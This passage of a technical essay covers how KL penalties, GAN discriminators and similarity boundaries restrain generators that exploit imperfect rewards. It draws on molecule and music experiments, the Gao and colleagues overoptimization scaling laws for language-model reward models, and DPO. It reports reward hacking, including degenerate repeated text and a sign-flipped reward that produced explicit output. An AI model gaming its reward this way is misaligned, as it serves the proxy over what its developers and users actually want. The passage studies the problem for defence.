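Goodfellow and colleagues proved the formula on the left. The formula on the right shows that a perfect discriminator's odds that an output is real equal a density ratio, the output's probability in the data divided by its probability under the generator. An output that the generator produces nine times as often as it appears in the data gets $D^* = 0.1$, and one that the generator has almost stopped producing gets nearly 1. If the generator matches the data exactly, every output gets 0.5.

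The discriminator's odds give a density ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the generator's outputs, is exactly $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$. A reward equal to the log-odds would therefore act as a KL penalty measured from the data itself, without a reference model or its faults.

ORGAN uses $D$ rather than its log-odds, and $D$ cannot fall below zero, so an output loses at most $\lambda$ however unrealistic it is. Under a KL penalty, making an exploit a thousand times rarer in the base model adds 6.9 nats to its penalty. Under ORGAN, once the generator produces an exploit often, $D$ is close to zero whether real data contain it once in a thousand cases or once in a million, so the penalty is almost the same. The scheme can work only because ORGAN also caps the metric at 1. An uncapped score like the logP reward in Sequence Tutor could always grow large enough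 to outweigh the discriminator.

### The exploit under a discriminator

In the earlier three-output example, a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ left the exploit with 83 per cent of the probability. Suppose the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 describe the data. A perfect discriminator between the data and that generator's outputs would score the ordinary output 0.91, the better output 0.78 and the exploit 0.001.

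Scaled to ORGAN's range, the metric scores are 0.1, 0.2 and, for the exploit, 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the total rewards are 0.504, 0.491 and 0.501. The discriminator detects the exploit with near certainty, but the mistaken metric score offsets this, so the total reward barely discourages the exploit. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the exploit has the lowest total, 0.40 against 0.58 and 0.55, and at $\lambda = 0.4$ it has the highest.

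As the exploit becomes rarer, the discriminator's estimate for it rises. Training settles when every output the generator still produces receives the same total reward, since otherwise it would shift probability towards outputs with higher rewards. Solving for that point gives the following shares.

| $\lambda$ | Ordinary output | Better output | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
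| 0.5 | 7% | 10% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 44% | 0.6% |

Below about 0.44, the generator produces only the exploit, which can't happen at the optimum under a KL penalty. At 0.7 it almost never produces the exploit, but the better output's share is only four percentage points higher than in the data. A KL penalty set to give the same gain would hold the exploit to 0.4 per cent, so even a perfect discriminator has no advantage here. A discriminator could have an advantage only because real reference models have faults, but real discriminators have faults too.

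### Molecules

Guimaraes and colleagues trained their generator on 5,000 molecules drawn from a set of 134,000 with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms each. They first trained it by maximum likelihood for 250 passes through the data, then trained copies for up to 100 more passes with SeqGAN, with a metric alone as the reward, or with ORGAN at $\lambda = 0.5$. The metrics were druglikeness, ease of synthesis and a score they called solubility, computed from logP.

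The base model produced 75.9 per cent valid strings and scored 0.48, 0.23 and 0.30 on the three metrics, with a diversity of 0.64. SeqGAN, which had no metric to pursue, raised validity to 80.3 per cent and left the other numbers almost where they were. The other methods gave these results:

| Metric in the reward | Method | Valid strings | Score on that metric | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
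| Druglikeness | Metric alone | 97.1% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| | ORGAN | 88.2% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | Wasserstein ORGAN | 85.0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ease of synthesis | Metric alone | 97.7% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | ORGAN | 96.5% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| | Wasserstein ORGAN | 97.6% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Solubility | Metric alone | 92.7% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| | ORGAN | 94.7% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| | Wasserstein ORGAN | 94.1% | 0.54 | 0.90 |

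The discriminator reduced the gain most on solubility, where ORGAN achieved about half the gain of metric-only training. Part of the lost gain was worthless, because the model trained on the metric alone had learned to score well with the single-atom molecule "N" and monotonous chains such as "CCCCCC", much as Sequence Tutor had. Guimaraes and colleagues reported that the discriminator discouraged these patterns and that the generator reached good scores with more complex molecules, but they gave no count of the simple strings for either method. The discriminator did not reduce the gain on ease of synthesis, and the Wasserstein variant beat metric-only training on druglikeness.

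The paper also credits the adversarial setting with keeping the samples diverse, but its table gives that claim little support. On druglikeness, diversity was 0.80 with metric-only training and 0.55 with ORGAN, which is below the base model. On the other two metrics, the two methods were within 0.04 of each other. Only the Wasserstein variant was consistently higher. The paper's conclusion names reinforcement learning as a main driver of diversity, since diversity tended to be higher whenever the reward included a metric.

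The diversity measure is part of the problem, because it compares each generated molecule with a random sample of the training set and gives a higher score the fewer substructures they share. A generator that drifts from its data will therefore look diverse, even if all its molecules resemble one another. This may explain why the Wasserstein variant trained for ease of synthesis scored a perfect 1.00. That model's druglikeness fell from 0.48 to 0.20, and its solubility score rose to 0.84, higher than that of any model trained for solubility. Very simple molecules would produce such scores, and a constraint keeping the model close to its data should have kept it from generating them.

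There is better evidence that the discriminator preserved string length. Training strings averaged 15.42 characters, and the adversarially trained models kept that average without an explicit rule about length. Metric-only training shortened the strings to 9.4 characters when it rewarded ease of synthesis and lengthened them to 21.3 when it rewarded druglikeness. The discriminator could probably detect length easily because the researchers padded every string to a fixed size with a filler character.

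Guimaraes and colleagues call this a "capacity ceiling", and they saw something similar in druglikeness, where the best generated molecules scored no higher than the best in the training data. They note that this could be a drawback in drug discovery, where the outliers may be the most valuable molecules. Keeping a generator close to typical data discourages exceptionally good molecules as much as reward exploits, since both are rare.

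### Melodies

The music experiment used 1,000 folk tunes, each 36 tokens long, and two simple metrics. Tonality measured how often a tune used the perfect fifth, an interval most listeners find pleasant. The ratio of steps measured how often the tune moved to a neighbouring note of the scale. Diversity was the average number of edits needed to turn one generated tune into another, so here it did measure variety within the generator's output.

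| Metric in the reward | Method | Score on that metric | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 0.007 (tonality), 0.010 (steps) | 0.221 |
| None | SeqGAN | 0.005 (tonality), 0.010 (steps) | 0.187 |
| Tonality | Metric alone | 0.478 | 0.100 |
| | ORGAN | 0.372 | 0.268 |
| | Wasserstein ORGAN | 0.177 | 0.268 |
| Ratio of steps | Metric alone | 0.829 | 0.321 |
| | ORGAN | 0.632 | 0.433 |
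| | Wasserstein ORGAN | 0.622 | 0.134 |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 generated tunes.

Plain ORGAN scored about three quarters as high as the model trained on the metric alone and produced more varied tunes in both cases, so the music results support the diversity claim better than the molecule results do. The Wasserstein variant did best on molecules but had the lowest diversity of the three when trained on steps.

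Even varied tunes may not resemble folk music. ORGAN raised tonality to more than fifty times the base model's level, while the ratio of steps fell from 0.010 to 0.0002. Some fall was inevitable, because two neighbouring notes can't form both a step and a fifth. But a reliable discriminator should have given such melodies much lower scores. Either it didn't detect the change, or the reward from the metric outweighed the lower scores, as in the three-output example. No listeners judged the quality of the tunes. When the researchers varied $\lambda$, they found an intermediate value that gave both high tonality and high diversity, but it depended on the model, the data and the metric, so developers would have to search for it each time.

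### Why text generators went back to likelihood

SeqGAN lowered diversity in both of ORGAN's experiments, from 0.64 to 0.61 for molecules and from 0.221 to 0.187 for melodies. Researchers who applied GANs to text had the same problem on a larger scale. They had hoped adversarial training would fix exposure bias, the mismatch that occurs when a likelihood-trained model learns from human text but has to continue its own. Many of them reported better sentences without checking whether the sentences varied.

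Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, compared these systems with a plain likelihood model whose sampling temperature they lowered. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest words, which makes the text cleaner but less varied. They measured quality on synthetic data from a known source by how improbable the generated text was under that source, so lower scores are better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best GAN in the comparison 6.91. The likelihood model scored 9.40 at normal temperature and 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. At a temperature near zero it scored 4.58 while repeating a single sequence, so a quality score alone is not enough to judge a generator.

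When the researchers also measured diversity, the likelihood model matched or beat the GANs at every level of diversity. If anything, the comparison favoured the GANs, because the researchers ran 300 trials to tune their own GAN, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The best GANs had long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training had changed them least. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

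In theory, adversarial training ends with the generator matching the data, so this loss of variety means that training did not reach the theoretical solution. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator would collapse onto a few outputs. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap between GANs and likelihood training. Its system, ScratchGAN, was slightly better than likelihood training at global consistency and slightly worse at local consistency. Adversarial training was the harder method, and by then there was little reason to prefer it for imitating text.

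These results suggest that a discriminator can itself reduce the variety it is supposed to protect. But they concern imitation, where likelihood training is a direct alternative. They don't settle whether a discriminator is useful for restraining a generator trained on some other reward, since likelihood training can't optimise a metric.

### Later evidence from molecular design

ORGAN also imitated molecules poorly. *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for molecule generators, included an ORGAN implementation that supported only the tests of resemblance to training data. Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reproduces the scores. Only 37.9 per cent of ORGAN's strings were valid, against 95.9 per cent for a recurrent network trained on likelihood. Another measure compares a chemistry network's representations of generated and real molecules, and its best score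 is 1. ORGAN scored 0.000 and the recurrent network 0.913. A single implementation may not show the method at its best, but the gap is very large.

AddCarbon, a trivial program that inserts one carbon atom into a training molecule, scored 0.871 on the same measure. High resemblance therefore doesn't prove that a generator is useful, but a score of zero is still a bad sign for a method meant to keep molecules realistic.

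REINVENT, released the same year as ORGAN and still in use, anchors its generator to the frozen base model. Its developers, Olivecrona and colleagues, noted that replacing their fixed score with a discriminator would make the method a kind of GAN, but they kept the score fixed. No direct comparison of the two systems under the same reward has shown which anchor is better. The frozen model has the practical advantage that it does not have to be trained in balance with the generator.

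ORGAN's penalty on duplicates has outlasted its discriminator. The survey *Game of GANs* (2021) reports that MolGAN, a rival that generates molecules as graphs, achieved better chemical scores than ORGAN but produced few distinct molecules. It attributes this to MolGAN's adversarial reward and metric, neither of which encouraged variety, and contrasts them with ORGAN's penalty on repeats. In *Memory-assisted reinforcement learning for diverse molecular de novo design* (2020), Blaschke, Engkvist and colleagues found that reward-trained generators still tended to produce similar or duplicate molecules, and added a memory to counter this. REINVENT4 can likewise penalise molecules that share a core structure once the generator has produced enough of them.

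#### When the predictor is wrong

ORGAN's metrics were formulas, but drug designers usually want molecules that act on a particular protein, and they estimate that activity with predictors trained on laboratory results. Iktos' *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) describes how chemists who make the proposed molecules usually find many of them inactive, mostly because training has over-optimised the predicted scores while the real ones stagnated or fell.

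Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, devised a way to detect this without a laboratory. They split the data for a protein in half and trained three classifiers to predict activity. The first classifier supplied the reward. The second was trained on the same half of the data with a different random seed, and the third was trained on the other half. If the generator were finding active molecules, all three scores should rise together. Across three proteins and three search methods, the first classifier's score rose well above the other two, and the third's sometimes fell. Many top-scoring molecules contained parts that were reactive or practically impossible to make. The researchers recommended stopping when the second and third classifiers' scores stop rising.

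Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but disputed the explanation. They set aside a tenth of the original data and found that the classifiers already disagreed there. For one protein, even the molecules that the reward classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules, with as few as 40 active ones. When Langevin and colleagues built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and began the search from molecules like those in the predictors' data, the gap largely disappeared.

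Their result implies that an anchor such as a discriminator or a KL penalty won't help when a predictor is wrong about ordinary molecules, because a generator can exploit the errors without leaving the data. The remedy there is a better predictor. But even in the repaired tasks, where the predictors agreed, the recurrent network produced molecules that chemists would not want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. An anchor to real molecules could reduce this kind of fault, and none of the three search methods had an explicit one.

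#### Staying where the predictor is reliable

Anchoring a generator to its base model does not solve the problem of a weak predictor, as AstraZeneca researchers showed with REINVENT4 in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*. They used a predictor trained on 800 molecules as the reward, and a second predictor trained on about 36,000 as a stand-in for true activity. The reward rose strongly, but the second predictor's score did not rise with it. The weak predictor overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, roughly an eightfold error in concentration, and the error grew during training.

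The researchers tried two remedies that use the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty. The first adds certainty to the score as a further goal, and the second keeps the score unchanged but gives uncertain molecules less weight in each update. The weighting worked better in this test. It raised the share of predicted hits that the stronger predictor confirmed from about 0.5 to 0.75, and nearly doubled the number of confirmed hits. Using both remedies together did not improve the results, and in some simulated tasks it sharply reduced the number of hits.

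One of those simulations helps explain when over-optimisation occurs. The researchers added random noise to a correct score, with more noise for molecules further from the training data. The generator drifted towards the region where the score was reliable even without a remedy, apparently because noisy rewards gave it nothing consistent to learn. A trained predictor, by contrast, gives the same molecule the same wrong score every time, so training can exploit its errors.

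Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, replaced the gradual charge with a boundary. Their system, DyRAMO, measures how similar a molecule is to the nearest one in each predictor's training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $s_i$ is that similarity for property $i$, $v_i$ the predicted desirability and $w_i$ a weight, the reward is

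$$R(x) = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A high predicted score cannot compensate for a molecule being outside the boundary. ORGAN's discriminator keeps molecules close to the generator's training examples, whereas DyRAMO keeps them close to each predictor's training examples, which are the relevant ones for judging whether its predictions can be trusted.

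Choosing the thresholds $\rho_i$ is difficult because strict ones may leave no molecule that satisfies them all. DyRAMO repeats the design process, searching for the strictest thresholds that still allow good scores. Yoshizawa and colleagues tested it on inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target, with metabolic stability and membrane permeability as further goals. The search produced thresholds of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. Without thresholds, the predicted properties improved but the molecules looked nothing like known inhibitors, whereas the designs made with them contained a ring structure characteristic of such drugs.

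The researchers then removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO generated one of them, gefitinib. This is encouraging, but the generator may have been trained on gefitinib, since it learned from 224,153 molecules in the public ChEMBL database and the researchers don't describe removing the drugs from that data.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability. Two nearly identical molecules can differ greatly in activity, which chemists call an activity cliff, so a predictor can be badly wrong about a molecule well inside the boundary. With thirteen properties instead of three, most of the thresholds had to be low. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest new laboratory data or physical simulation for molecules beyond the predictors' reach. There is some evidence that simulation can help. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a review, describes a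 generator whose reward included simulated fit to a receptor, and laboratory tests later confirmed some of the molecules it designed.

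## How far a language model can be pushed before quality falls: experiments with a gold reward model

Developers of language models also often train against a predictor, which estimates which of several texts people would prefer. It learns from a limited number of human judgements, so a generator can exploit its errors just as a molecule generator exploits a weak model of activity. Finding out when this starts is expensive because people have to read the outputs. Some researchers have therefore replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model lets them measure how far a generator can move from the reference model, in nats of KL divergence, before quality falls.

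### Human preferences as the reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the KL penalty from Sequence Tutor to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book in a positive tone. People read four continuations and picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained the generator on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the frozen original model.

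The labellers judged only the tone, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also trained a model without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the samples they printed, this model continued every passage with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and its average score corresponded to 99.97 per cent positive. An entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied but no more readable, so the entropy half of the KL penalty is not enough without the log-probability half. REINVENT's sulphur test had already shown that the log-probability half is not enough on its own either.

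Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the frozen model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target for the divergence and let the coefficient adapt:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

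If the divergence is 20 per cent or more above its target, $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent at each update until the divergence comes down. The targets were 10 nats for positive tone and 6 for vivid description. Ten nats is a generous limit for a continuation of 24 tokens. A generator could reach it by producing only texts from a set that the frozen model samples once in 22,000 attempts.

With only 5,000 comparisons as training data, labellers preferred the new model's positive continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time.

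OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model sought low ratings while staying close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty kept the text fluent but did not affect which fluent texts the reward favoured.

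The penalty also could not correct faulty labels. When the team trained a model to summarise news articles, it copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84 per cent of cases. The researchers disagreed with the labellers, and suspected that those who wanted to work quickly had treated copying as a sign of accuracy.

### When people judged the over-optimised summaries

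Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarisation, using larger models and supervising the labellers much more closely. Their best generator had 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own about 65 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained several generators against an early version of the reward model, each with a different KL coefficient, to see how far they could optimise before quality fell. Labellers compared the results with the posters' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the labellers' preference fell increasingly far below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

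Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They used best-of-n, which means drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, for $n$ up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

The KL coefficient can also be too small or too large when training a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were best at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

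### A reward model in place of the labellers

Human judgements gave a few points on each of these curves. To find their shape, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation. They scaled the gold score so that the initial generator averaged zero.

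Gao and colleagues optimised with PPO and with best-of-n. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it still defines a distribution over outputs, and one can calculate its divergence from the base model exactly. For each output, let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random output, and for the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

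$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91 nats, and for $n = 60{,}000$ it is 11.00 − 1.00, or 10.00 nats. Drawing sixty times as many samples adds only about 4.1 nats.

### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they fitted

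$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In these laws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.

The peaks occur where the derivatives are zero, which means $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning. Substituting the solutions back into the laws gives the height of each peak.

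| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Under best-of-n, the gain in quality disappears at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it disappears at $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, so quality falls more gradually.

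The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the law predicted the new results well. They were more cautious about the law for reinforcement learning, which probably fails near the start of training because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

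Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed while $\beta$ fell. The KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. If $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 3 to 4 with $\alpha$ fixed, the peak comes at 7.4 times the KL divergence and is about twice as high.

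*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found the same tendency in ordinary preference training. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the KL coefficient shrank. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was more robust and did better at a smaller coefficient. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark suffered less from small coefficients than others did, probably because GPT-4 judges it and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models. A benchmark can therefore hide over-optimisation when its judge also supplied the reward model's training data.

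The amount of data also mattered. Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores, but the constants did not vary with the amount of data as cleanly as they did with the proxy's size. The generator's size mattered less than one might expect. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

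#### Two kinds of error in the proxy

Gao and colleagues link the constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If one selects an output whose proxy score is $c$ above average, its gold score is on average

$$c \cdot \frac{\text{variance of gold}}{\text{variance of gold} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

above average. With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is real. This kind of error makes the gold score rise more slowly, which lowers $\alpha$, but it can never make the gold score fall.

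A fall in quality must have another cause, which could be noise of a different shape, such as errors that are enormous for a few rare outputs. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the generator leaves the range of the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to errors of this kind.

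If they are right, retraining the proxy on the generator's new outputs should help. Suppose a generator covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a fresh proxy at each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the law gives a final gold score of

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d\log k$$

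The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to later work and expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

#### How good the gold standard is

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy rated highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-rated of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The highest-rated of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

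The gold model can itself prefer a worse answer. The experiments measure how far a small model departs from a large one, so they can't detect errors that the two share. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that labels may not match what people really want. In that case, over-optimisation could begin before the gold score peaks.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty because of a separate test, in which they varied the penalty's coefficient while keeping the generator and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger coefficient made training settle at a smaller divergence, but a run without the penalty had about the same gold score when it reached that divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

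The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The formula for the optimum would lead us to expect this, because $\pi^*$ has the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence, and its derivation doesn't involve the true reward. A higher proxy reward at the same divergence makes a generator better only if the true reward is also higher.

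The result is compatible with the poor human ratings that InstructGPT received at a penalty coefficient of 0, and with the film-review experiment in which PPO without a penalty produced less natural text. Neither experiment compared generators at equal divergence, and an unpenalised run may do badly only because it went on too long. Developers can prevent this with a penalty or by stopping earlier, but either way they need an independent measure of quality to choose the coefficient or the stopping point. In practice, the penalty helps because training settles down, so it matters less exactly when they stop.

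This result may not generalise. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the initial generator even in runs without an explicit penalty. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

The reward also differed from the one in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, where labellers judged only tone and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. InstructGPT's reward model scored whole answers and presumably gave gibberish low scores, so coherence depended less on the penalty. A music generator trained on a few rules of harmony is closer to Ziegler and colleagues' experiment.

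### Why equal divergence can mean unequal change

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised a generator, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human judges. When PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, labellers found the summaries about equally good, but the PPO model had moved further from its starting point.

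Best-of-n only reweights the base model's outputs by their rank, and its divergence from the base model grows with the logarithm of $n$. PPO changes the generator in steps that each build on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Some of a generator's KL divergence from the base model may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a generator learns to begin every answer with a harmless phrase that the base model uses once in a thousand answers. This adds 6.9 nats, more than choosing the best of 1,000 answers does, but makes the answers no better or worse. A dangerous change can add much less. If a generator behaves like the base model on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining one always gives an answer that the base model would produce with probability $e^{-50}$, the average divergence is only 0.05 nats.

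Even within one method, the KL divergence needed to reach a given reward can vary with the length of training. In their experiment with the sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward any generator could reach at each divergence by reweighting samples from the base model according to the formula for the optimum. After two million training samples, PPO was still well below this limit, but longer training closed most of the gap. A KL budget that suits one algorithm and length of training may therefore be wrong for another.

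The proxy score was a better scale for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against it, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores and then reached a higher peak gold score.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some later methods omit the separate reward model, and one might hope that this would remove the problem. The best known, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), uses the formula for the KL-penalised optimum in reverse. If a generator is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. The generator's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. For each prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO computes the difference between their implied rewards,

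$$z = \beta\,(\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l)$$

where $\rho_w$ is the preferred answer's probability under the generator divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Training then minimises $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, which is small when the generator has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose KL budgets, the models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through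 the data. Quality fell less in larger models, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The rise and fall is therefore well established, although its exact formula is uncertain.

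Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. The data contain two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the reverse. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the generator gives those two answers equal probability. It can give them half each, or give nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data.

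This exposes a weakness in how these methods use the reference model. Under PPO, the KL penalty applies to whatever the generator produces. DPO compares the generator with the reference model only on answers in the dataset, so its loss does not directly penalise unusual answers outside it. The training statistics were also of little use for detecting the problem, since for DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implied reward predicted preferences had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

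### How much preference data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias later proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), along with a rule for setting the budget.

Their mathematical model has a large stock of possible answers. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The dataset contains $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. A base generator chooses among relevant answers without regard to reward and so earns $\mu$ on average. A trained generator can use the comparisons, but its average divergence from the base generator may not exceed $K$ nats. Its gain $\Delta$ over $\mu$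 then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The budget and the data each impose a ceiling, and the lower one applies.

The ceiling from the budget follows from a standard inequality. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under $Q$. Take $P$ as the trained generator, $Q$ as the base generator and $f$ as $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Because rewards are normal under the base generator, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

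$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where the gold score rises in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

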